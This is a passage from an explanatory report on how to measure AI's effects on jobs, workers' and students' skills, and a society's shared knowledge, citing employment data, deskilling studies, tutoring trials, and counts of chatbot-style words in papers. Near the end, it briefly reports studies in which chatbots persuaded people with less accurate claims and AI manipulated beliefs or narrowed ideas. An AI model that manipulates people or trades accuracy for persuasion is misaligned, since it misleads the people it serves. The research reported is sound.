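The Danish result is the more informative of the two about cause, because it links employment to adoption at the firms themselves. It is less informative about what happened later, since the paper appeared in 2025 and AI has improved a great deal since. A more recent working paper from Denmark's central bank uses monthly records. *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) cites that paper and the Yale tracker as evidence that aggregate data do not yet reflect displacement.

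A loss confined to young people in exposed occupations could easily disappear in a national total. Imagine a workforce of one million, of whom 20,000 are in their early twenties and do exposed jobs. If employment in that group is 19% lower than it would otherwise have been, the shortfall is 3,800 jobs:

3,800 / 1,000,000 = 0.38%

This would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in the economy when spread over more than three years. The effect on unemployment could be even smaller, because many of the 3,800 will have gone back to college or taken other jobs, and someone with a law degree working in a café counts as employed.

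The Yale comparison is also limited because it leaves out people looking for their first job. The household survey classifies unemployed people by their last occupation, and someone who has never worked doesn't have one. A graduate who has never worked and has spent a year applying for programming jobs raises the unemployment rate but doesn't affect the average exposure of unemployed people's occupations.

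The national evidence counts strongly against claims that AI has already caused mass unemployment. If large numbers of exposed workers were losing their jobs and not finding others, the Yale researchers should have noticed. The evidence is much weaker against the claim that a small group has lost opportunities, and the Stanford payroll data are better suited to testing that claim.

### Twelve indicators of an economic takeoff

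On 10 June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a public platform called the AI Economic Indicators. It includes the monthly Canaries dashboard and the Takeoff Tracker, which is designed to detect signs that AI is causing explosive economic growth. The project starts from a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who asked whether the economy was approaching a "singularity" in which growth would keep accelerating, and concluded that it was not near.

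The theory is that machines would increasingly replace people in producing things, including more machines. Output would no longer depend on how many people were available to work, and an ever larger share of income would go to *capital*, meaning the owners of equipment, software and other assets. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* grades twelve statistics by how far they have moved in the direction this theory predicts. In June 2026 the grades were:

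| Grade | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private business assets |
| Mild evidence | Computing equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral evidence | Growth in output, in labour productivity and in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain); real interest rates; energy consumption; two measures of how much spending on goods ends up with capital, counting the whole supply chain |

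To assign a grade, the Lab fits a trend to each series up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It then simulates the values the series could have taken since 2019 if it had stayed around its 2010 level, with its usual fluctuations. A recent average higher than 80% of the simulated values is mild evidence of takeoff, and one higher than 95% is strong evidence. An average in the lowest fifth is contradictory evidence, but no indicator received that grade.

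If the twelve indicators were independent and fluctuated around their 2010 levels, each would have a one-in-five chance of reaching at least the mild grade. We would then expect 2.4 of them to reach it, and five did. But using 2010 as the baseline makes high grades more likely for any series that was already rising. The Lab chose 2010 deliberately, because it counts the persistence of an old upward trend as evidence. It notes that both "strong" indicators are continuing their historical upward trends, so "strong evidence" here does not mean that something has changed since ChatGPT.

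The Lab sees no decisive evidence of takeoff. Growth in output and productivity, which would have to change if AI were transforming the economy, was close to normal. The mild grades for computing equipment and electricity are consistent with data centre construction, which could happen with or without a later productivity boom.

None of the twelve directly measures harm. Faster growth could make most people richer or leave many without work, and the grades would look the same. The capital share comes closest because it shows how income is divided between capital and labor, but it doesn't show where the income goes afterwards. For example, a pension fund that owns shares in a chip maker receives capital income on behalf of retired workers.

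### The signals Europe might watch

European officials have been considering what their own tracker should measure. In June 2026, the European Policy Centre and the Open Markets Institute brought economists, civil servants and civil society groups together in Brussels to rank possible indicators. Goodger and Wierzbicka report that the participants gave four indicators the highest priority: vacancies for junior jobs, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in firms' structure attributable to AI, and labour's share of gross domestic product.

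Data on junior vacancies address the main gap in California's tracker. An employer that decides to take on fewer graduates will usually advertise fewer posts, months before a fall in employment becomes clear. But advertisements record only an intention to hire. A company may fill ten posts from one advertisement or leave an old one online after it has stopped recruiting. Statisticians would also need a consistent definition of "junior", because an employer that starts asking for two years' experience may be describing the same job as before.

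Exposure and adoption data don't measure employment outcomes, and participants complained that people often treat an occupation's exposure to AI as its risk of displacement. Adoption data would help correct this, since companies may not use a system that could do the work. Current evidence on adoption in Europe comes from self-reports by businesses and individuals.

Changes in firms' structure could include the loss of a layer of junior staff or middle managers. This indicator is harder to collect than the others because someone has to decide whether AI caused a change before counting it. For example, a company that removes its junior analysts after buying an AI system may also have lost a large client that month.

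Goodger and Wierzbicka want the European Commission's employment department to run the tracker and publish live dashboards. The Commission has already promised an expert group on AI and the labour market, whose tasks include finding better early-warning tools.

### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, capital's share of American income is still rising along its historical trend, so labour's share is still falling.

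A lower share doesn't mean that workers earn less. Suppose an economy has an income of $100 billion, of which employees receive $52 billion. If companies use AI to cut $2 billion from their wage bill and keep the money as profit, labour's share falls to

50 / 100 = 50%

But if pay stays the same and selling computer chips brings in an extra $4 billion of profit, the share is

52 / 104 = 50%

AI is responsible in both cases, but workers have lost income only in the first. Both may be happening in the American economy, along with changes unrelated to AI. For example, when a company replaces employees with freelancers, employee compensation falls even though people still do the work.

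The decline also began before chatbots existed. If labour's share had been falling by 0.2 points a year, four more years at that rate would lower it by 0.8 points without any contribution from AI. To estimate AI's effect, economists would have to subtract the fall they expected anyway, and their estimate would depend heavily on which earlier years they used to project that fall.

Researchers could learn more by checking whether pay takes a smaller share of income at firms that use AI heavily than at similar firms that don't. This would require reliable figures on how much each firm uses AI, which Goodger and Wierzbicka say only AI providers can collect. They propose legally requiring providers to give researchers access to this data.

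## Tests of what people can still do without AI

Employment records can count the people who still have jobs, but not whether those people are getting worse at them. A loss of skill is hard to notice while AI is switched on, because the system makes up for what its user has lost. Suppose an auditor used to find 80 of every 100 errors in a company's accounts. After two years of working with an AI system, her results are:

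With AI: 90 errors found, 10 more than before

Without AI: 70 errors found, 10 fewer than before

Her firm knows only the first result, because she always has the system on. To get the second, it would need an *unassisted test*, which measures what people can do with AI switched off. Her unassisted skill matters when the system is unavailable. It may also matter when the system makes a mistake, since somebody has to recognise the error.

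### Polyp detection in four Polish clinics

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. A higher rate is associated with better protection against cancer.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. A trial at the clinics switched the system on or off according to the date, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. It leaves out the first 100 procedures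 at each clinic after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the system.

Before: 226 / 795 = 28.4%

After: 145 / 648 = 22.4%

The 95% confidence interval for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged.

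The study had no comparison group of clinics that went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which was a large change. The clinics used the spare capacity to take patients off their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Patients from the waiting list may have differed from earlier patients in ways that age and sex don't capture, and the reason for referral was missing for 37% of those examined without AI. The clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. They also had no data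 on how long the doctors spent looking.

In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, which is better than the 22.4% they managed without it but worse than the 28.4% they had managed before they had the system. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials comparing AI with unaided doctors may have exaggerated its benefit, because the unaided doctors had already come to depend on it. But the same three rates could result if the waiting-list patients had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection both with and without AI. Doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 unaided colonoscopies in both periods, although numbers this small could hide a modest change.

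A longer study found no loss of skill. Okumura and others followed doctors at a single centre for three years, using more than 4,700 colonoscopies from patients matched on their characteristics. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, reports that detection without AI did not deteriorate. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved even when the system was off, while those who started lower neither improved nor declined. The editorial acknowledges that the team included developers of the AI system. It attributes the decline that Budzyń and colleagues found especially to less experienced doctors, but all 19 doctors in their study were highly experienced, so inexperience can't explain why the two studies disagree.

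Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. Until someone runs one, the Polish result justifies continuing to measure unaided detection but is too weak to establish that AI made the doctors worse.

### Learning with AI

The Polish doctors were already skilled when they began using AI, but beginners who rely on it may never acquire the skills they need. This is a particular worry in occupations where junior jobs serve as training. It is easier to study than the loss of existing skills, because researchers can randomly assign people to learn with or without AI.

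Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran an experiment for Anthropic with 52 programmers. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives 17%. The AI group was also not significantly faster at the tasks. The biggest difference in scores was on questions about debugging, or finding faults in code, which people need to do to check AI-written code.

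Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. The four who delegated everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven others, who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result scored 86%. Shen and Tamkin point out that this approach looks almost the same as delegation. However, the participants chose their own approach, so those who asked more questions might have learned more with any approach.

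The experiment also showed that it is hard to keep AI out of a test. In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform where they could record participants' screens. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) had a similar problem. Students who had studied with AI scored higher on tests but were also more likely to break the rules on the first test. A national survey that people answered at home on their own computers would be at least as vulnerable to this problem.

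The programmers spent less than an hour with Trio and took the quiz straight afterwards, so the result is evidence of slower learning rather than lasting harm. Evidence from whole courses is more mixed. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proof in which about half of 153 students, chosen at random, got AI support earlier than the rest. While only they had it, their homework scores were 2.56 points higher. On a midterm exam without AI, they scored an estimated 2.47 points lower, though the difference was not statistically significant. A teacher who looked only at the homework would have concluded that the students with AI were learning more.

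Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, found a much larger gap of this kind over a longer period. They had 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese secondary school students, who started using AI at different times. Students' homework scores rose by 18% after they started, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Average homework time dropped from 64 to 45 minutes, according to Zhang's *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (2026). Scores on the high school and university entrance exams fell by 24% and 18%, and these losses took about two years to emerge fully.

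These students chose for themselves whether to use AI, so the results are less reliable than those of an experiment. Comparing students who had started using AI with those who hadn't yet accounts for lasting differences in ability. But a student who had lost interest in school might start using AI for that reason, and would then show the same pattern of better homework and worse exam results.

The OECD's incident monitor lists the study as a single entry titled *Generative AI Use by Students Causes Significant Decline in Academic Performance*, although any harm appears only in averages across 26,811 students.

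The most encouraging evidence comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), which involved 7,200 students. Instructors designed their own AI tools, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would start using them at once and which would wait a term. On exams without AI, students in the classes that started at once did 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations better than students in the classes that waited. Most of the instructors made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before they could see an answer. This may have helped, but the trial was too small to show which designs worked. Students in the waiting classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots. If so, the trial compared planned with unplanned use of AI, and its result is compatible with the losses in China.

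*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* calculates an average learning gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other experiments. AI can help people learn, although it hindered learning in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. An average over such different uses can't predict how well students will learn with whatever chatbot is on their phone.

### Two tutoring trials with opposite results

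Two randomised trials from autumn 2025 show that the presence of an AI tutor is a poor indicator of learning. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone that Google DeepMind made public in June 2026. In October, Liu, Sweet and colleagues reported a trial at the University of Maryland in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*.

| | Sierra Leone | Maryland |
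|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763, in 48 school maths classes | 2,379 undergraduates, taught by 30 instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks | One semester |
| Tool | Gemini's Guided Learning feature | A study assistant based on GPT-4o |
| How students used it | In pairs, in half of their maths lessons, led by a teacher | On their own, if they wanted to |
| Uptake | 69% used it for at least 12 hours | About 15% used it at least once |
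| Measure | Maths test run by an outside organisation | Final course grade |
| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 | −0.37 between sections of the same course; −0.29 across all courses |

The gain in Sierra Leone would move a student from the middle of the group up to about the 60th percentile, while the loss of 0.37 at Maryland would move one from the middle down to about the 36th.

It is doubtful that using the tutor caused the loss at Maryland. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) argues that too few students used it. If the 85% who never opened the tutor were unaffected, the average could fall by 0.29 only if those who did open it lost

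0.29 / 0.15 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations

A drop that large would take a student from the middle of the class almost to the bottom, even though about 40% of users had only one session. The tutor might also have affected students who didn't use it, for example if an official AI tool made them feel freer to use ChatGPT. Differences between instructors could also explain the result, because the trial randomised only 30 of them. Final grades are also a poor test of what students can do without AI, since they can include work done at home with any chatbot.

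The Sierra Leone trial has a better outcome measure, but Google was testing its own product, and eight weeks is too short to detect losses like those in China, which took two years to emerge. Students who were already good at maths gained more, so weaker students may have gained little or nothing despite the average gain.

Even with these reservations, the trials give reason not to use adoption as a proxy for skill. Scores rose in Sierra Leone, where students used AI heavily, and grades fell at Maryland, where few students used the tutor. In the Chinese schools, about 80% of students reported using AI and exam scores fell. A second study by Liu followed 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona who had access to an AI maths tutor. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that regular users scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at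 all, perhaps because they were more motivated. An education ministry couldn't tell from hours of AI use alone whether its students' skills were improving or declining.

### A proposal to monitor whole populations

Each of these studies covers one skill in one place. *The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026) proposes regular monitoring of more general capacities across whole populations. The proposal draws on the history of pollutants such as lead, which regulators once considered safe at low levels. Šucha argues that laws such as the EU's AI Act make a similar mistake by assessing each AI system separately. Recommendation feeds, predictive text and chatbots may each seem harmless but together affect people who use all of them for years.

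Šucha proposes measuring exposure to AI by its frequency, duration and intensity, the number of different systems a person uses and the age at which they use them. Šucha would also measure five capacities as outcomes, each with a hypothesis about how AI might damage it and what would count against that hypothesis.

| Capacity | Proposed instrument | What would weaken the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
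| Sustained attention | Sustained Attention to Response Task, a standard laboratory test | No change over time beyond people's existing traits, no difference between populations with different exposure, or changes that fully reverse |
| Emotional self-regulation | Difficulties in Emotion Regulation Scale, a questionnaire | No decline among heavy users over time, or a decline that earlier differences fully explain |
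| Social connection | Questions in surveys such as the European Social Survey | No decline in empathy with more AI-mediated contact, for the same total amount of social contact |
| Independent decision-making | Experimental tasks, and questions about reliance on algorithms | Heavy delegation in some areas leaves competence in others unaffected |
| Identity coherence | Sense of Coherence scale, a questionnaire | No association with exposure to personalised algorithms |

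In the first three years, researchers would collect baseline data from pilot populations with different levels of exposure and check whether exposure predicts these outcomes better than demographic differences alone. AI developers would start testing a method for assessing cumulative effects in the second year. Between the third and fifth years, the measures that proved valid would go into existing surveys, such as the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, the European Social Survey and national health surveys, and a review would follow. Šucha accepts that the case for intensive regulation would be weaker if the first phase found no significant associations.

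Nobody has yet validated the scheme. Šucha calls the population-level hypotheses speculative and considers the evidence strongest for decision-making, where studies have linked using satellite navigation to poorer spatial memory. For attention, the evidence is mostly correlational and the associations are small to moderate.

The plan states in advance what would count against each hypothesis, which is a strength, but some of the conditions need work. Even if attention recovered fully when people stopped using AI, those who kept using it would still be harmed. Several instruments also rely on self-reports, and someone who lets an app make most of their choices may report no difficulty deciding. The attention test and the decision-making tasks seem the most promising because they come closest to unassisted tests.

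The existing surveys aren't well suited to testing the hypotheses either. Three of the five conditions require evidence of change or decline, ideally from the same people over several years. PISA tests a new sample of 15-year-olds each time, so it can show that one cohort did worse than another but not that any student got worse. A baseline started now would also be too late to measure people before they were exposed to AI, especially since Šucha's definition of AI includes recommendation systems that many of them have used since childhood.

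### Existing skill surveys and earlier declines

For school subjects, PISA is probably the best existing indicator. Students in dozens of countries take it under supervision, and it is designed to make scores comparable over time. But the OECD runs it only every few years. Rounds were three years apart until the pandemic delayed the 2021 round to 2022, and the gap after the 2025 round is four years. In the United States, the National Assessment of Educational Progress is more frequent, normally testing samples of children aged about nine and 13 in reading and maths every two years.

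Adults are harder to track. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tests literacy, numeracy and problem-solving, but its first two rounds were about a decade apart. Most interviews for the second round took place in late 2022 and the first half of 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for long, so the round is a useful baseline. A third round after a similar interval would not come until the 2030s.

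Scores were already falling before generative AI could have had much effect. In PISA, average reading and science scores across OECD countries had been falling slowly for about a decade by 2022, and maths scores fell by a record of about 15 points between 2018 and 2022. Students sat almost all of the 2022 tests before ChatGPT's release. Adult literacy had also stagnated or declined in most countries that took part in both rounds of the adult survey.

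The baseline for any later fall therefore depends on why scores were already falling. Suppose a country's average reading score was 500 in 2018 and 490 in 2022, and is 480 four years later. If the earlier decline would have continued at the same rate, the expected score is also 480:

480 − 480 = 0

But if school closures caused the first fall and scores should then have stayed level, the expected score is 490:

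480 − 490 = −10

The same test results are consistent with no effect of AI and with a loss of ten points.

Researchers could learn more by linking test scores to AI use and comparing students who started using it at different times, as Strömberg and colleagues did. The pandemic affected both early and late starters, so it is less likely to explain a gap that opens between them. This comparison requires testing the same students repeatedly. School systems that already test every child each year could add a few questions about AI use and have results long before the next round of PISA.

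At work, the best candidates are quality measures that employers already collect. Many clinics continuously record their adenoma detection rate, and they could use it to test how well doctors perform without AI by switching the AI off on randomly chosen days and recording which days those were. If some clinics introduced AI later than others, researchers would also have the comparison group that the Polish study lacked.

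Switching off AI to test doctors could harm patients, however. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, so doctors may be more likely to miss an adenoma on a day without AI. As the systems improve, clinics will find it harder to justify switching them off. Testing doctors on recorded colonoscopies would avoid that risk, but doctors who know they are being tested may look more carefully than usual.

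## Measures of epistemic health

People could pass every unassisted test and still be badly misinformed, because most of what anyone knows comes from someone else. A doctor who can read a clinical trial critically still relies on journals to publish honest ones. *Epistemic health* means how well a society forms accurate beliefs, corrects errors and maintains shared sources of knowledge. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, call measuring it across a whole society an open problem. Some of its parts are easier to measure than others:

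| Part | Possible measure | Is there an accepted measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of public beliefs | Survey questions with known answers | For single topics; no agreed set of questions represents public knowledge as a whole |
| Ability to tell true from false | Share of true headlines people believe, minus the share of false ones | Yes, in experiments, though the result depends on which headlines researchers choose |
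| Trust that matches reliability | How often people accept a source's claims, compared with how often the claims are right | In experiments; regular surveys mostly ask only how much people trust a source |
| Diversity of ideas | Similarity between texts, arguments or research topics | No |
| Upkeep of shared sources | Numbers of editors, corrections, visits and donations | Many counts exist, but no standard for how much upkeep is enough |

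The second measure needs both true and false headlines. Suppose people believe 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones. After a campaign against misinformation, they believe 50% and 20%:

Before: 70 − 40 = 30 points

After: 50 − 20 = 30 points

If people become more sceptical of all headlines, a survey that asks only about false ones will record a success, even though people are no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Similarly, a fall in trust could be an improvement, because someone who accepts every answer from a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten trusts it too much.

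The parts of epistemic health can also conflict. If the last believers in a flat Earth changed their minds, accuracy would rise and diversity would fall. Anyone who wanted a single index would have to decide how much weight to give each part.

### Excess words in biomedical abstracts

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) measures how many scientists use AI to write. It adapts the method used to estimate excess deaths to word use. Using 15.1 million English-language abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, it calculates the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word.

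To project a word's expected frequency in 2024, they used 2021 and 2022, before chatbots could have had much influence. Suppose a word appeared in 4.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 4.3% in 2022. If it kept rising at the same rate for two more years, its frequency in 2024 would be

4.3 + 2 × (4.3 − 4.0) = 4.9%

If a word was expected in 4.9% of texts but appeared in 9.9%, the excess is 5 percentage points. For words that had been getting rarer, Kobak and colleagues assumed no further fall after 2022, which made any excess smaller.

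The excess gives a lower bound on the share of abstracts that AI helped to write. For example, if a chatbot edited 200 of 1,000 abstracts, about 10 of those 200 might have contained the word anyway. If the chatbot added the word to another 50 of the 200 and left 140 without it, the excess would be 50 abstracts, or 5%, although the true share is 20%.

The excess for the word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points. To find more of the AI-edited abstracts, Kobak and colleagues counted those containing at least one word from a list. A list of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 points, and a separate list of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. They averaged the two and concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024, or roughly 200,000 papers a year.

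Unlike excess deaths, excess words provide some evidence of their cause. Earlier surges came from subjects that scientists had started to study, such as Ebola and Zika. Even at the peak of COVID-19 research in 2021, the share of abstracts containing any of four words for the disease was only 6.9 percentage points higher than expected. The 2024 surge consisted almost entirely of words that could appear in a paper on any subject. "Delves", for example, was 28 times as common as expected. It is hard to think of anything except chatbots that would make researchers in fields as different as cardiology and dentistry start using the same words at the same time.

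### From a lower bound to an estimate

A follow-up from the same group tries to estimate the true share. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed the full text of 1.2 million open-access papers and projected each word's frequency from five earlier years instead of two. In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. The excess of 17 points is a lower bound, as before. But 33% of AI-edited abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, so even if every edited abstract contained it, only the other 67% would add to the excess. The share of edited abstracts must therefore be at least

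0.17 / 0.67 ≈ 25%

If the list of words is long enough, nearly every AI-edited text will contain at least one of them, and the lower bound will be close to the true share. But if the list is too long, almost every human-written paper will also contain a listed word, leaving too few papers in which to detect an excess. Holzwarth and colleagues chose the list that gave the highest bound without too much statistical error. In simulations where the true share was known, their estimates were within two percentage points of it.

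By this method, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI assistance in December 2025. A paper counts toward the 89% even if AI was used to edit only one section. Among passages of equal length, the researchers found signs of AI assistance in 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections.

The new estimate for abstracts published in 2024 is 31%, more than double the earlier 13.5%. Most of that difference comes from the better method, and some may come from the different collection of papers. Joining the two series would therefore greatly exaggerate how fast AI use had grown.

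The baseline is also becoming less reliable. A projection from 2018–2022 is reasonable for 2023, but by 2026 people may have picked up words that chatbots often use from reading their output, or may be avoiding those words to avert suspicion of using AI. Holzwarth and colleagues think both effects are small compared with direct editing, and their results broadly agree with surveys, including one from mid-2025 in which over 70% of researchers said they used AI to help them write.

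### Better English or worse science

Counts of excess words in scientific papers indicate how widely AI has been adopted, but they can't show whether the science got worse. Unlike the deaths counted in excess mortality, an extra "crucial" is at worst an irritation. A researcher in Seoul who asks a chatbot to correct her English adds to the excess, and so does a *paper mill*, a business that sells fake studies.

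The differences between countries could suggest either benefit or harm. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that AI assisted 37% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries in 2025 and 72% of papers from elsewhere. The marker words used to be much rarer in the second group, and are now about equally common in both. This could mean that scientists who struggled with English can finally compete on equal terms. It could also mean that papers are becoming more alike, perhaps in their reasoning as well as their wording. (The gap in use may be smaller than it looks, since native speakers may be better at noticing and deleting words like "delves".)

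Evidence of harm would have to come from measures of the papers' quality, such as the rates of invented references, failed replications and retractions. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that invented references are becoming more common, which is closer to a measure of harm than the word counts are. But the word counts can't identify which papers used AI, so they can't support a direct comparison of error rates in assisted and unassisted papers.

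Researchers could instead compare journals, testing whether errors increased most where AI use increased most. In the 2024 data, the excess was 25 points at *Sensors*, an open-access journal, and 7 points for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* together. Simply finding more errors at *Sensors* wouldn't prove much, since less selective journals probably had more errors before chatbots existed.

The method is still useful as an indicator of adoption. Some publishers and funders restrict AI in peer review or require authors to disclose its use, and Kobak and colleagues suggest using excess words to check whether people follow these rules.

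### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia publishes detailed records of its traffic, but its many automated visitors make it hard to count readers. Pew Research Center (2026) excluded traffic that Wikipedia had identified as bots, along with any page that got less than 5% or more than 95% of its views from mobile devices, a sign of automation. It counted more than 88 billion bot views in 2025. It also cites a report from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, that human page views were about 8% lower in 2025 than in the same months of 2024. The Foundation attributes the fall to chatbots and AI search summaries. In its draft annual plan, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) calls the decline "a structural shift".

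AI search summaries probably account for part of it. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) found a substantial relative fall in search traffic to English Wikipedia after Google introduced AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports a University of Washington estimate that the summaries cut search referrals by about 5%. Google disputes the metric. Industry estimates suggest that 70–80% of Wikipedia's traffic comes from search. At 75%, the loss would be

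0.05 × 0.75 ≈ 4% of all visits

This is about half of the 8% fall, although the comparison is rough because one figure is for referrals and the other is for page views. The effect on searches that displayed a summary must be larger, because Google showed summaries for only some queries.

Traffic to Wikimedia's sites had been weakening before chatbots arrived. *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), an essay by a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, reports that total views fell from 194 billion in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025, while the number of internet users grew by 83%. Henner calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire" and attributes much of the decline to younger people who scroll instead of searching.

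A lost visit to Wikipedia isn't necessarily a harm. Someone who reads the correct date of a battle in a search summary knows the date as well as someone who clicked through to the article. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, the Wikimedia Foundation is concerned that fewer visitors may mean fewer volunteers and donors. Wikipedia could then deteriorate, along with the chatbots and search summaries that rely on it.

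According to Henner, new volunteer registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. But edits rose by 37%, and Henner considers the encyclopedia better than ever. The worry is that the work now depends on fewer people, who will be hard to replace. Like the traffic figures, these figures start long before ChatGPT and don't isolate its effect.

*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2025) compares Wikipedia articles that resemble what ChatGPT would write on the same subject with articles that do not. After ChatGPT's release, editing and viewing fell more for the similar articles, at least among popular, newly created ones. This is evidence that AI reduced contributions, though it doesn't show that those articles became less accurate.

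To show harm, researchers would need evidence that errors were becoming more common or lasting longer. Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, so they could measure how long errors lasted before editors corrected them. They would also need experts to check a random sample of articles each year, since the page history can't reveal errors that nobody has noticed.

### Fewer public questions and more AI-written news

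Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions in public, has declined much more steeply than Wikipedia. Users posted around 200,000 questions a month at its peak in the mid-2010s and a few thousand a month by the end of 2025. The number was already falling before ChatGPT, but it fell far faster afterwards.

Somebody had probably already answered many of the missing questions, and a programmer who gets the same answer from a chatbot in ten seconds is better off. The possible harm is to others who later have the same problem, because they can find an answer on Stack Overflow but not one in a private chat. The total number of questions doesn't distinguish duplicates from new problems. A better indicator would be how long correct answers to common problems with newly released programming tools take to appear anywhere in public. If that time were growing, and chatbots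 were also getting those problems wrong, programmers would be losing help that AI hadn't replaced.

Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of American news articles. Such estimates depend on software that detects AI text, and Holzwarth and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly found these detectors inaccurate. The share of articles also doesn't show how much AI text people read, since thousands of automated weather reports may have fewer readers than one front-page investigation.

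Even a perfectly accurate figure would measure adoption rather than harm. Marchal and colleagues point out that AI-generated content can be trustworthy, and that people can mislead with a genuine photograph taken out of context. To treat the 9% as a sign of harm, researchers would need to show that AI-written articles contain more errors than human-written articles about similar events, or that their readers end up with less accurate beliefs.

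### Experiments on what people believe

Experiments can measure beliefs before and after contact with AI. Marchal and colleagues cite several in which chatbots changed people's political views. Two of these show why persuasion alone is a poor indicator of harm. In a 2024 experiment by Costello and others, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In 2025, Hackenburg and others tested a range of models on almost 77,000 British adults and found that the techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

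Counting only how many people changed their minds would not distinguish the two experiments. A statistic would also have to record whether their beliefs became more accurate. Experiments also can't show the effect on a population, because outside the laboratory people choose which chatbot to use and what to ask it. Anthropic used a classifier to look for distorted beliefs in Claude conversations, which reflect real use but provide no comparison group.

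*Sociopolitical Risks of AI*, a position paper, cites a 2024 finding that people looking up political topics sought confirmation of their views more often with AI-powered search than with ordinary search, even when the underlying sources were balanced. More confirmation-seeking is a plausible warning sign, but people who look for agreement sometimes find out that they were wrong.

Kobak and colleagues cite an experiment on the narrowing of ideas, in which Padmakumar and He had people write essays with different language models or without any. Essays written with a model trained on human feedback were more alike than those written without help, while an earlier model without that training had no such effect. Similar essays don't prove that their writers had come to think alike. To show that, researchers would need to test the same people later without assistance.

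*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) brings together evidence on three ways AI could cause decline across a society. AI can persuade and manipulate people, it can take over so much of their thinking that they lose the ability to do it, and feedback loops can narrow the range of ideas that people and AI systems draw on. Yang and colleagues say AI is already making ideas more uniform. They argue the three are likely to amplify one another. For example, someone who has stopped checking claims should be easier to manipulate. If so, an indicator that follows only one of them could understate the danger. They also think AI could be "an unprecedented lever for improving epistemics", so a monitoring system should be able to register improvement as well as decline.

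### Proposals for monitoring a whole society

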